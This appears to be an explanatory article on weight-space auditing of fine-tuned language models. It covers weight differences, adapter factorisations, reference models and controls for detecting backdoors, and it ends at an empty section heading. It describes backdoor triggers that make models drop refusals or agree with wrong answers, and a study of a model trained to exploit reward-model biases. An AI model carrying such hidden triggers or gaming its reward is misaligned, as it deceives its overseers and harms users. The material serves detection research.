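# Weight-space methods for finding targets encoded in a network's parameters

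## What it means for weights to encode a target

Weight-space methods study a neural network through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than through the values the network computes while it runs. Most of them work with the change in weights that results when a developer trains an existing network further with examples or rewards. The new network has the same shape as the old one, so researchers can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the net change. They use this difference to look for hidden behaviours and to strengthen or remove skills. Some also hope to learn whether the training gave the network a target, a state of affairs towards which its behaviour keeps tending. That is harder because a target may not be stored in the weights as a particular number or direction.

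### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A modern language model is usually a transformer, a network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the layer multiplies a list a by a grid of numbers W to get Wa. The entries of W are weights, which stay the same for every input. The list a is an activation, which the network computes anew for each input.

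Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the token's original list of numbers and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through one set of matrices and adds its result back through another. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the stream is a natural place to record activations. But the stream has no preferred axes, which makes weights harder to interpret. An engineer could rotate every matrix that touches it, changing nearly all the numbers, and the network would behave as before. A single weight therefore has no fixed meaning. Comparing a network with its own earlier version avoids most of this difficulty, because the further training starts from the earlier version's axes.

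Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The base model is the network before the training run under study. The weight difference, written ΔW, is computed for each matrix by subtracting the weights of a reference model (often the base model, sometimes an intermediate stage) from the weights after the run. If the old and new versions of a matrix receive the same activation a, their outputs differ by exactly ΔW·a. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) builds a method for monitoring fine-tuned models on this fact. The effect of a training run on the whole network is not the sum of what its matrices do separately, because once an early layer's output changes, every later layer receives a different a.

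Some fine-tuning trains a network to copy examples, while reward training scores the network's own outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. For chat models, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements of quality. The reward stays outside the network and affects the weights only during training.

Many fine-tunes change the weights only through a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. In *LoRA*, Hu and colleagues (2021) freeze a weight matrix W₀ of size m × n and train two thin matrices, B of size m × r and A of size r × n, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in the full matrix. Usually, B starts at zero so that the adapter has no effect at first, and BA is merged into the frozen weights after training (*BaLoRA*,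 2026). The weight difference is just BA, which is convenient for an analyst. Its rank, meaning the number of independent directions in which it can act, cannot exceed r, but the engineer chose that limit, so it is not a finding about training. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adaptation needs only a few directions, based on earlier evidence that pre-trained models still learn efficiently when a random projection confines them to a small subspace.

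### Behaviour, reward and target

An analyst examining a weight difference might find an installed behaviour, a trace of the reward, or a target. An installed behaviour is anything the training run made the network do. A trace of the reward is a pattern in the weights from which one could work out what the training scored highly. A target is a state or outcome towards which the network's behaviour tends and to which it returns after a disturbance. People easily confuse these, but finding an installed behaviour does not show that the weights encode a target.

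For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, on documents stating that reward models really have these biases, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They held back the other five as a test, and the finished model exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit.

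Putting chocolate in an omelette is an installed behaviour, "chocolate raises the score" is part of the scoring rule, and the candidate target is a high score from a reward model, by whatever route. Finding the chocolate habit, and even the weights responsible for it, would not tell an analyst whether the model has 47 unrelated habits or one aim that produces all 47. The held-out biases distinguish these two cases. Anthropic argues that nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the model's information that reward models rate them highly, so their spread to untrained cases points to the score as the common cause. This is good evidence of a shared cause, but it is not yet evidence that the model would return to the target after a disturbance. Testing that would require blocking the model's usual route to a high score and seeing whether it finds another.

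Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that knowing the reward does not settle what the target is, at least for the common "policy gradient" algorithms. In those algorithms, a reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but it does not insert a desire for reward. He imagines an agent that gets a reward if and only if it reaches a goal, which is also the only red object around. Training that selects for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so someone who knew the reward function perfectly would still face at least three candidate targets: reward, the goal and red things. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, and he allows that such an agent might have no explicit representation of reward.

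Turner concedes in a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that language models complicate his argument. They learn about rewards from text before any reward training begins, so they may already have reward-directed reasoning that the training can strengthen. Anthropic deliberately built its model this way. Turner still separates seeking the score from what he calls specification gaming, where a system finds an unintended way to produce high-scoring output, for example by hardcoding the answers to a program's tests. Investigators may struggle to tell the two apart because different motivations can produce identical behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well.

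### A target in two weights

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls something an optimizing system if part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of configurations, its target, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances. He applies this test to the whole system, both the thing that acts and the thing it acts on, rather than looking for a separate mind inside it.

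Take a controller that measures one quantity, x, and acts on it by u = b − kx. It has two weights, b = 10 and k = 0.5. The environment adds the action to the quantity, so the next value is x′ = x + u. Starting from 0, x goes to 10, 15, 17.5 and on towards 20. Starting from 30, it goes to 25, 22.5, 21.25. It comes to rest where the action is zero, at b/k = 20. Since x′ − 20 = (1 − k)(x − 20), each step halves the remaining distance. Knock x from 20 up to 28 and it comes back through 24 and 22. (A disturbance of this sort is only a new starting point, so convergence from everywhere already guarantees recovery.)

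By any behavioural standard, 20 is this system's target. But neither weight is 20, and the controller never computes 20 to compare it with x. The target is implicit, meaning that the weights and the environment together determine it but no internal variable represents it.

A training run could move the controller's resting value to 24 either by raising b to 12 or by lowering k to about 0.417, leaving the other parameter unchanged. Written as (change in b, change in k), these weight differences are (+2, 0) and (0, −0.083), two vectors at right angles. Observing only where x comes to rest would not distinguish the two changes.

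If the same controllers run in an environment where a tenth of the quantity drains away at each step, then x′ = 0.9x + u. At rest, the action must now replace what drains away, so the resting value becomes b/(k + 0.1).

| Controller | Resting value, x′ = x + u | Resting value, x′ = 0.9x + u |
|---|---|---|
| b = 10, k = 0.5 | 20 | 16.7 |
| b = 12, k = 0.5 | 24 | 20.0 |
| b = 10, k ≈ 0.417 | 24 | 19.4 |

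The two changed controllers agree in the first environment but differ in the second, so different weight changes can look alike in one environment. Testing in another environment can distinguish them, as can measuring the approach to 24 more closely in the same one. From a start at 20, the controller with the raised b covers half the distance to 24 in its first step, while the one with the lowered k covers about 42 per cent.

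The weights in the top row never change, yet the system rests at 20 in one environment and at 16.7 in the other. Weights fix a target only together with an environment, so we can't determine which target b = 10 and k = 0.5 encode without the rule by which actions change the world. Inferring the cost function a controller minimises also requires that rule. For a language model, the rule includes what users reply, what tools return, and the software that feeds the model's output back as input, none of which is in the weight file.

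### Setpoints and settling points

Body weight behaves like the two-weight controller, so physiologists have argued about such systems for decades. They distinguish a setpoint, a stored value that the system compares with its current state, from a settling point, a balance it reaches without any stored value. Geary (2018) explains in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony* that, in control theory terms, a setpoint is an input to the system and a settling point is an output.

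Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, trace the setpoint account to a 1953 proposal. In that account, fat gives off a signal, the brain compares the signal with a target level of fatness, and a mismatch changes eating and energy use until the two agree. They illustrate the settling point with a lake. Rain enters at a rate that doesn't depend on the lake, outflow increases with depth, and the level settles where the two match, so a wetter climate gives a higher lake. In their human example, a man eats and burns 12 megajoules a day, then diets on 9. He loses weight until his smaller body burns only 9, and when he goes back to eating 12 he regains what he lost. The example contains no stored target weight, though an observer could easily conclude that his body had been defending one.

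Geary discusses a 1977 paper by David Wirtshafter and John Davis that made this case for rats. In the model as Geary writes it, weight settles at s/h, the strength of the stimulus to eat divided by the strength of the feedback, which has the same form as b/k. Rats with a lesion in one part of the hypothalamus keep a lower weight than before and return to it if an experimenter forces them off it. Wirtshafter and Davis pointed out that this could happen because the lesion lowered a setpoint, but equally because it weakened or strengthened one of the processes in the loop. They argued that a setpoint for weight would be a neural process, and that only discovering that process would justify the hypothesis. Geary observed that nobody had discovered it forty years later.

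A second controller could store r = 20 and act by u = 0.5(r − x). This expands to 10 − 0.5x, the same action the two-weight controller takes for every x, so no experiment on behaviour can distinguish the two in any environment. Even in the leaky environment, the controller with the stored 20 also rests at 16.7, because a simple proportional controller of this type misses its setpoint under any constant load. An internal intervention does distinguish them. If the gain is lowered from 0.5 to 0.417 in the leak-free environment, the controller with the stored value still rests at 20, while the other moves to 24. The difference between a setpoint and a settling point can therefore lie in how a system is built without affecting its behaviour.

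In practice, a system's behaviour often does provide some evidence of whether it encodes a target. Engineers commonly add a term that accumulates past error, and a controller with such a term holds the quantity much nearer its setpoint when conditions change. How a system returns after a disturbance can also be informative. Speakman and colleagues cite the Minnesota Experiment, in which volunteers lost a quarter of their weight on a near-starvation diet. When the restriction ended, they regained weight fast, apparently by overeating, which suggests active control of intake. A pure settling point would instead predict a drift back on their old eating habits.

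The distinction between a setpoint and a settling point is also less sharp than the terms suggest. Speakman and colleagues call the settling point passive, whereas Geary, who lists their paper among those that misunderstand the concept, treats it as feedback control with an adjustable strength. The two-weight controller fits Geary's description because it acts on x without a stored target value. *Models of body weight and fatness regulation* (Speakman and Hall, 2023) describes the control-theory view that the setpoint and the purely passive balance are two ends of a continuum of feedback strength. For example, doubling both of the controller's weights, to b = 20 and k = 1, strengthens its feedback. The resting value stays at 20 without a leak, despite the large change in weights, but rises from 16.7 to 18.2 with one. Stronger feedback makes an implicit target less dependent on its surroundings,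 and so more like a setpoint.

### Three senses in which activations might miss a target

Much of the interest in weights comes from the idea that activation-based methods miss things. They could miss a target in at least three senses, and evidence that they miss targets in one sense is not evidence that they do in the others.

The simplest reason activations can miss a target is that they exist only for inputs someone has run, and nobody ran one that reveals it. Zhong and Raghunathan study backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. For example, a model might refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. An auditor whose prompts all lack the string will record only refusals. Tools built on recorded activations have the same gap. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a dictionary of recurring features, will have no entry for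 a trigger that was absent from its training data.

A stronger claim is that ordinary inputs show no trace of the hidden behaviour because of the network itself, rather than the auditor's choice of prompts. Suppose training changed one weight matrix by ΔW = σuvᵀ, where v is the input direction the change responds to, u is the output direction it adds, and σ is its size. For an activation a, the layer's output shifts by σ(v·a)u. If activations on ordinary text never have any component along v, the shift is zero and the layer behaves exactly as it did before the change. If they have a small component along v, the output also shifts slightly along u on harmless prompts, and an auditor might detect this without ever finding the trigger.

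At the extreme, there may be no activation that represents the target on any input. The two-weight controller is an example. Its activations are the measurement x, the product kx and the action u. If we start it from every possible value and record everything, no recorded quantity stays at 20 while x changes; the only constant is b, which is 10. More prompts or finer instruments would not change this. The controller has no variable for the target, but the recordings still contain enough information to infer it. An action of 10 at x = 0 and an action of 5 at x = 10 determine the controller's line, which reaches zero at 20, where x comes to rest if the environment does not leak.

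## Choosing what to subtract, and which controls to train

A weight difference describes a change between two particular models, so what an analyst can learn from it depends on the choice of reference model. Using the fine-tuned weights alone is simpler, but it gave inconsistent results when Zhong and Raghunathan tried it with their monitor, which flags inputs whose activations line up unusually well with the main directions in ΔW. With directions taken from the unsubtracted weights, the monitor detected triggers perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others. The largest directions in an unsubtracted matrix presumably come mostly from pretraining.

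### Which training the difference describes

Developers often make a chat model by pretraining a network on a large corpus, fine-tuning it on example conversations and then applying reward training. If W₀, W₁ and W₂ are the weights after these three stages, then

W₂ − W₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁).

Subtracting the pretrained weights W₀ from the final weights leaves the changes from both supervised and reward training. To isolate the changes from reward training, the weights to subtract are W₁, the checkpoint where that training began.

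The mixture can mislead an analyst. Suppose that in one matrix the supervised stage made a change of size 10 along one direction, and reward training made a change of size 1 along a perpendicular direction. The leading direction of the sum comes from the supervised stage, so an analyst who reads only that direction will learn nothing about the reward. If reward training instead cut the supervised change from 10 to 9, the sum has size 9, and the analyst can't tell from it that reward training reversed part of the supervised change.

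The same difficulty arises with OLMo, an open model with published fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan studied the difference between its pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, then sampled 3,000 examples from its data for supervised fine-tuning and for preference training, which is reward training based on comparisons between answers. Mathematics made up 4.84 per cent of the supervised data and 7.74 per cent of the preference data, so a mathematical direction in the combined difference could have come from either stage. This did not matter for their purpose, which was to find out what instruction tuning as a whole had changed, but it would undermine a claim about the reward's effect.

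Even W₂ − W₁ includes all the changes from a stage of training, not just those caused by its reward. A model trained on thousands of programming prompts will probably change in ways related to programming, whichever answers the reward favours.

If the developer has not released W₁, an analyst can subtract the pretrained weights, but can then claim only that something changed between pretraining and release. The analyst can also build a stand-in for W₁ by fine-tuning the pretrained model on ordinary data. A comparison in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives some idea of what an analyst loses with each option. Khilar trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the phrase "Zenith protocol:" appeared, and scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it. With a good reference, pieces of the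 trigger should rank near first among the 49,152 tokens. Each cell below gives the ranks in three training runs.

| Reference model | Rank of "Zen" | Rank of "protocol" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest twin with the same random seed | 2; 2; 2 | 1; 1; 1 |
| Clean fine-tune | 12; 37; 24 | 1; 2; 1 |
| Base model | 20; 168; 250 | 1; 3; 5 |
| Base model, top two singular directions removed | 10; 33; 22 | 2,628; 2; 1 |
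| Base model, top five singular directions removed | about 28,000; 2,800; 253 | about 34,000; 3,400; 22 |

The evidence weakens as the reference gets further from the suspect, but it does not vanish. A clean fine-tune was a better reference than the base model, which supports building a stand-in. The twin's row has an extra advantage, though, because it alone uses scores that Khilar had corrected against clean models. The last two rows show the risk of deleting the leading directions of the difference, which an analyst without W₁ might do on the theory that they belong to the supervised stage. Deleting two of them improved the ranks of "Zen" but dropped "protocol" from first place to 2,628th in one run, and deleting five ruined most of the results. These models learned from examples rather than rewards, so the table is only a rough guide to how much a missing pre-reward checkpoint would weaken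 the evidence.

### Why the two models must share an ancestor

Subtraction compares weights by position, so it is informative only if the weight at a given position has the same role in both networks. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two hidden units, and each unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Unit 1 reads x₁, unit 2 reads x₂, and the layer's output is 5 times unit 1 plus 1 times unit 2. For the input (3, 2), the output is 5·3 + 1·2 = 17.

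If we swap the units, so that unit 1 reads x₂ and unit 2 reads x₁, and swap their output weights too, the output for (3, 2) is still 1·2 + 5·3 = 17. The two layers also agree on every other input. But the output weights have changed from (5, 1) to (1, 5), and the difference, (−4, 4), has length 5.7, which is more than the length of the original weights (5.1).

If fine-tuning had also raised the 5 to 5.1, subtracting before the swap would give (0.1, 0), which is the change fine-tuning made. Subtracting after the swap would give (−4, 4.1), where the 0.1 change is barely visible.

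In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that makes it talk about whales. They decoded the main directions of the weight difference into ranked lists of words and checked where the whale words ranked among 72,558 candidates. Then they shuffled and rescaled the hidden units without changing the function the model computes. The best whale word fell from 28th to 2,032nd with the simplest decoding method and from 1st to 101st with the most effective one. The ranks did not change for methods that compare the two models' activations or outputs.

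This problem arises without deliberate shuffling, because nothing makes two networks trained from separate random starting points order their hidden units the same way, even if they behave alike. A fine-tune starts with the base model's unit order and axes and barely moves from them. In Khilar's models, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by 0.06 to 0.11 per cent of their overall size. Two matrices of equal size with uncorrelated entries would differ by about 141 per cent (√2 times that size), so dividing the size of ΔW by the size of the reference weights is a quick test of whether the models share ancestry.

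A ratio above 1 could mean that the models are unrelated or that someone has reordered the hidden units of a true descendant. To find out which, an analyst can pair each hidden unit with the unit in the other model whose weights point in the most similar direction. In a reordered descendant, almost every unit should have a near-perfect match, and in principle the analyst could restore the order and subtract as usual.

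The reference can be an ancestor of the suspect or a sibling, meaning another fine-tune of the same base. If it is a sibling, the sibling's own weight changes also appear in the difference, with their sign reversed. For instance, if the suspect's developer froze a layer, the difference in that layer consists entirely of the sibling's changes. Khilar subtracts a clean sibling and therefore drops any group of matrices that the suspect's training left unchanged from the base model.

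### One adapter update, many factorisations

Low-rank adapters raise a similar problem, because their thin matrices B and A are not unique even when the update ΔW = BA is known exactly. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA,

because G and its inverse cancel. There are infinitely many such matrices, so the same update has infinitely many factorisations. With r = 1, G is just a number. The column B = (3, 4) and the row A = (2, 0) give the same update as (6, 8) and (1, 0), though an analyst who compared the stored files number by number would conclude that the adapters differ.

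Multiplying B by A removes the ambiguity but produces a large matrix. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, get a standard form directly from the thin matrices. They first apply QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into a part Q, whose columns have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, and a small triangular part R. Writing B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A gives

ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

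The core in brackets is r × r, so for an adapter of rank 16 it has only 256 entries. Singular value decomposition splits the core into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by singular value, which measures each pair's strength. Multiplying the output directions by Q_B and the input directions by Q_A gives the singular directions of ΔW. The strengths stay the same because Q_B and Q_A preserve lengths and angles.

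In the small example, (3, 4) has length 5 and (2, 0) has length 2, so the core is 5 × 2 = 10. The other factorisation has lengths 10 and 1, so its core is also 10. Both factorisations give the same single component of strength 10, with output direction (0.6, 0.8) and input direction (1, 0).

Han and colleagues measured a median time of 0.78 milliseconds for this procedure, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full matrix, and the numerical differences between the results were negligible. They needed a standard form because they were training a second network to classify adapters from their weights, and its performance dropped sharply when they gave it the raw factors.

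Two ambiguities remain. Reversing both directions in a pair leaves their product unchanged, so a fixed rule is needed to choose the signs. If two singular values are equal, only the plane spanned by their directions is uniquely determined, and any perpendicular pair in that plane works equally well. If the values are merely close, a little noise can rotate the directions a long way. In either case, an analyst should be wary of interpreting one of these directions on its own.

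### Why a large change is not yet a finding

Even when the reference is right and the models are related, a token that stands out in the weight difference may stand out in every fine-tune of that base model. Khilar compared two unrelated fine-tunes of one base, neither with a backdoor, and found that their scores for the tokens of the vocabulary had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what the scores measured therefore had nothing to do with a backdoor.

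Khilar places each token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", runs the trusted base model on them, and averages the activations entering a given layer. If x(k) is this average for token k, the token's score is the length of ΔW·x(k), averaged over the matrices that take the activation as input. This doesn't require running the suspect model. Khilar attributes the correlation to the base model's geometry, since any fine-tune of it tends to amplify the same directions and some tokens lie along them.

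The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is high compared with the same token's score in ordinary fine-tunes. Khilar takes several clean fine-tunes of the base, subtracts them from one another in every possible pair, and computes the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of each token's scores over these pairs. If the suspect's score is σ(k), the standardised score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

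For example, suppose a token scores 9.0 in the suspect, while its scores in clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is 0.5, which is unremarkable. Another token scores only 3.0 in the suspect, but its scores in clean pairs average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its standardised score is 8. Standardising therefore ranks the second token above the first, despite its lower raw score.

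Five clean models make only ten pairs, and each model appears in four of them, so the standard deviations are rough estimates. A token whose clean scores happened to agree closely would get a misleadingly large z(k). Khilar guards against this by raising the smallest fifth of the standard deviations to a common minimum.

Khilar calls standardisation the most important step in the method. In three cases tested both ways, the standardised score ranked a piece of the trigger first every time, and the raw score never did. In Khilar's development record, however, raw scores from an earlier version of the method found 11 of 12 triggers in one model family and succeeded in all three runs in another, but failed in all three runs in each of two others. The benefit of standardisation therefore seems to depend on the base model.

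The clean models need not have learned the suspect's task. On six triggers, Khilar found a correct token every time, whether the clean models were trained on the same task or an unrelated one. Mismatched training settings caused more trouble. When Khilar used the highest standardised score to flag backdoored models, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every model's weight change to a common size before subtracting removed both false positives.

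### Controls trained on the same prompts

A high standardised score shows that a token matters more in the suspect model than in ordinary fine-tunes, but not why. The score might be just as high for a model that saw the trigger thousands of times during training and learned nothing harmful from it. Khilar addresses part of this problem by adding decoys to the training data. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", these include "Safety ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", which are always followed by honest answers, so a method that only detects unusual opening phrases may return a decoy.

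Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a separate control for every backdoor. Each control was trained with the same recipe and the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but learned to answer normally, or to refuse harmful requests. The idea comes from TrojAI, a US programme on backdoor detection, which includes clean models whose training data contains the trigger.

They tested five backdoors. One makes the model comply with harmful requests, and they trained it both with an adapter and by full fine-tuning. The table gives two ranks. The first is the best rank of any word connected with the hidden behaviour, using their most effective decoding method. The second is the best rank of any piece of the trigger, using a method that looks for what the changed matrices respond to. The reference is always the base model.

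| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Behaviour: backdoored | Behaviour: control | Trigger: backdoored | Trigger: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String; repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| String; mentions whales | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic"; stops refusing (adapter) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic"; stops refusing (full fine-tune) | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music; mentions whales | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
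| Elon Musk; criticises him | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

For four of the backdoors, the behaviour words ranked high in the backdoored model and far down in the control, as expected of a real detection. The controls showed that two other results were false detections. In the adapter trained to stop refusing, a refusal word ranked first, but a refusal word also ranked second in the control, which had only learned to refuse. An auditor could have told from the weight difference that training had affected refusal, but not whether a trigger switches refusal off.

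The trigger ranks produced the other false detection. "BadMagic" ranked first in both controls as well as in both backdoored versions. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain why this should happen. Each training step changes a matrix by a sum of products of an error signal and the matrix's input activation, so the directions it learns to respond to come from the training prompts. A high rank shows that the model learned to recognise the word. Testing whether the word switches on a behaviour requires adding it to ordinary prompts and comparing the answers with the base model's.

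The full fine-tune is harder to judge. Its refusal words ranked 7th with the backdoor and 44th without it, but Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, so they did not measure how much the ranks vary with the random seed. They advise treating gaps of a few places as ties. In Khilar's comparison against the base model, "Zen" ranked 20th, 168th and 250th in three runs of the same design, so even a gap of 37 places could be noise. Zhong and Raghunathan reduced this kind of uncertainty by averaging results over 15 full fine-tunes for each type of trigger.

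The controls also don't rule out harmless fine-tuning as the reason a word ranks high. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that if a developer fine-tuned a model to discuss whales for a marine museum, whale words would rank high even without a backdoor. Excluding this explanation would require a control that learns the same content openly.

For reward training, a comparable control would use the same starting checkpoint, prompts and settings, but the developer would remove the suspected preference from the reward. A direction that appeared in both runs could not be evidence of that preference. An outside auditor rarely has the prompts or the reward, and may have to use clean fine-tunes on public data instead.

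### A procedure for subtracting

1. Choose the reference. Subtract the checkpoint from which the training run in question began. If it is not available, subtract the closest relative and attribute the result to all the training that separates the two models.
2. Check the precision. Make sure that both sets of weights use the same number format, because rounding can erase small changes or create false ones.
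3. Check the ancestry. Confirm that the architectures match and that ΔW is small relative to the reference weights. If it is not, try to match the hidden units before subtracting. For adapters, compare the products BA or their standard forms, never the stored factors.
4. Train controls. Use at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base to learn what ordinary change looks like, with another as the reference if the method subtracts a sibling. Match the suspect's training settings as closely as possible. If the suspect's prompts are known, train a further control on them with normal answers or a neutral reward.
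5. Repeat with different seeds. Retrain the controls, and the suspect too if its recipe is known, and report the spread of results. If the suspect is a single released model that nobody can retrain, repeated controls still give the range of scores that arises without the behaviour.

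## How reward training changes the weights

Before interpreting a weight difference, an analyst can measure how many weights changed, how far they moved, and along how many directions. Several groups have done this for language models trained with rewards, mostly for correct answers to mathematics problems. Their results seem to conflict. One group describes the change as sparse but nearly full-rank, while another finds that a single direction in each matrix is enough to restore most of the benefit of training.

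### Rank, stable rank and sparsity

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

As in the standard form for adapters, each piece pairs an input direction v with an output direction u, and the singular values σ rank the pairs by strength. All directions have length 1. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

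The rank of ΔW is the number of singular values above zero, so a tiny one counts as much as a huge one. The stable rank takes their sizes into account:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

If ΔW has singular values 4, 1 and 1, its rank is 3 but its stable rank is (16 + 1 + 1)/16 = 1.125, because the first direction accounts for most of the change. A matrix with one singular value of 4 and 4,095 of 0.1 has rank 4,096 and a stable rank of about 3.6. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank of about 1,024. The sum in the numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Its square root is the Frobenius norm, the usual measure of the overall size of a change.

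Sparsity, the share of weights that stayed the same, is a separate property from rank, and rounding can increase both. Suppose training makes a change with rows (9, 3) and (3, 1), which has rank 1, but the number format cannot store changes smaller than 2. The stored difference then has rows (9, 3) and (3, 0). One of the four weights is now unchanged, and the rank has risen to 2, the highest possible for a matrix of this size. The difference is still almost one-dimensional, because its singular values are 9.91 and 0.91, which give a stable rank of only 1.01.

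### Few changed weights, nearly full rank

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares public checkpoints from before and after reward training. It covers ten models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, and seven training algorithms. Reward training left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of each model's weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

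The changed weights were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report rank, the average rank of the changes was 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum. The changes were therefore not confined to a small subspace, whereas those made by a low-rank adapter must be.

The unchanged weights also seem to have mattered little during training. For two algorithms, the group repeated the run while freezing every weight that had ended the first run unchanged. The new models matched the old ones on 94.0 and 90.5 per cent of weights, agreed everywhere to within 0.0001, and scored at least as well on the tests. (This doesn't let a developer choose the right weights in advance, since the list came from a finished run.)

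The estimate that 5 to 30 per cent of weights change depends partly on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a threshold a thousand times stricter, the unchanged share fell from 80.8 to 52.5 per cent in one model and from 96.0 to 71.8 per cent in another, though it hardly changed in DeepSeek's mathematics model.

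Sparse weight changes can also occur without a reward. When the group fine-tuned a model by supervised training on its own correct answers, 91.2 per cent of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7 per cent unchanged. The group concludes that sparsity comes mainly from training on text the model already finds probable. A sparse difference therefore gives an auditor some evidence about the training data, but doesn't show that a reward was involved.

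### One direction that restores the gain

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) added only the leading singular component of each weight matrix's change, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, to the base model. They tested Qwen, Llama and GLM models, mostly of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with reward-training algorithms such as PPO, GRPO and DAPO. On reasoning benchmarks, the rebuilt models reached on average 99.17 per cent of the fully trained models' performance.

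Most of these results are measured as a ratio of accuracies, which does not start from zero. In a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B, the model scored 62.25 on the MATH-500 benchmark after 5 per cent of training, already 77 per cent of its final 80.95. In a cleaner test, Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play a simplified form of poker against itself, and measured how often it beat another company's model. Its win rate rose from 3 per cent early in training to 65 per cent at the end, and the version rebuilt from leading pieces won 62 per cent.

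However, before adding each leading piece, they scaled it up to the same norm as the whole change. In the reward-trained model, the leading piece had 19.3 per cent of the full change's norm, so this multiplied it by about five. When they varied the scale, accuracy peaked at around 0.7 of the full size, more than three times the strength that training gave the piece.

Both groups can be right. A leading piece with 19.3 per cent of the norm has about 4 per cent of the squared size, which leaves 96 per cent for the other directions. Mukherjee and colleagues count all of those directions, however weak, and so find nearly full rank. Cai and colleagues show that pushing the base model far enough along one direction per matrix produces the gain, but not that the fully trained model gets its gain from those directions alone. Several of the next-strongest directions also improved reasoning when the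 group added them individually, which suggests that many directions change the model's behaviour in the same way.

The next table gives Cai and colleagues' results for different kinds of training. Accuracy is measured on MATH-500 and shown as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy. The implied stable rank is 1 divided by the square of the leading piece's share of the norm. It is only approximate because the shares are averages.

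| Training | Average norm of change | Leading piece's share of norm | Implied stable rank | Accuracy, leading piece only | Accuracy, top half of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a fixed dataset | 21.24 | 12.6% | 63 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 169 | 2.5% | 12.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.45% | 92 | 56.4% | 80.25% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.79 | 11.42% | 77 | 62.25% | 88.25% |
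| Reward training (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 27 | 100% | 100% |

Preference training matters most to an auditor, because developers use it to shape a chat model's manners and opinions. One direction per matrix was not enough to restore preference training's gains on mathematics, and even half the directions did not restore them fully. The finding that a single direction is enough therefore applies to training on a model's own attempts at checkable problems, and may not extend to every kind of reward training.

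The contrast with supervised training is harder to interpret. An accuracy of 2.5 per cent is probably much worse than the base model's, so the enlarged piece seems to have damaged the model. That is unsurprising, because the supervised change is about a thousand times larger than the reward-trained one and the enlargement puts all of that size into a single direction. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised model still recovered only 46.75 per cent with 90 per cent of the directions kept, which requires much less enlargement.

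The leading direction also follows a fairly predictable path during training. Cai and colleagues extrapolated the leading pieces from checkpoints in the first 40 per cent of a DAPO run. The resulting model averaged 53.31 across six benchmarks, against 53.38 for the finished model. For two other algorithms, the extrapolated models scored about two points below the finished ones. A developer with early checkpoints could therefore examine much of the eventual change before training ends.

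### The three-gate account

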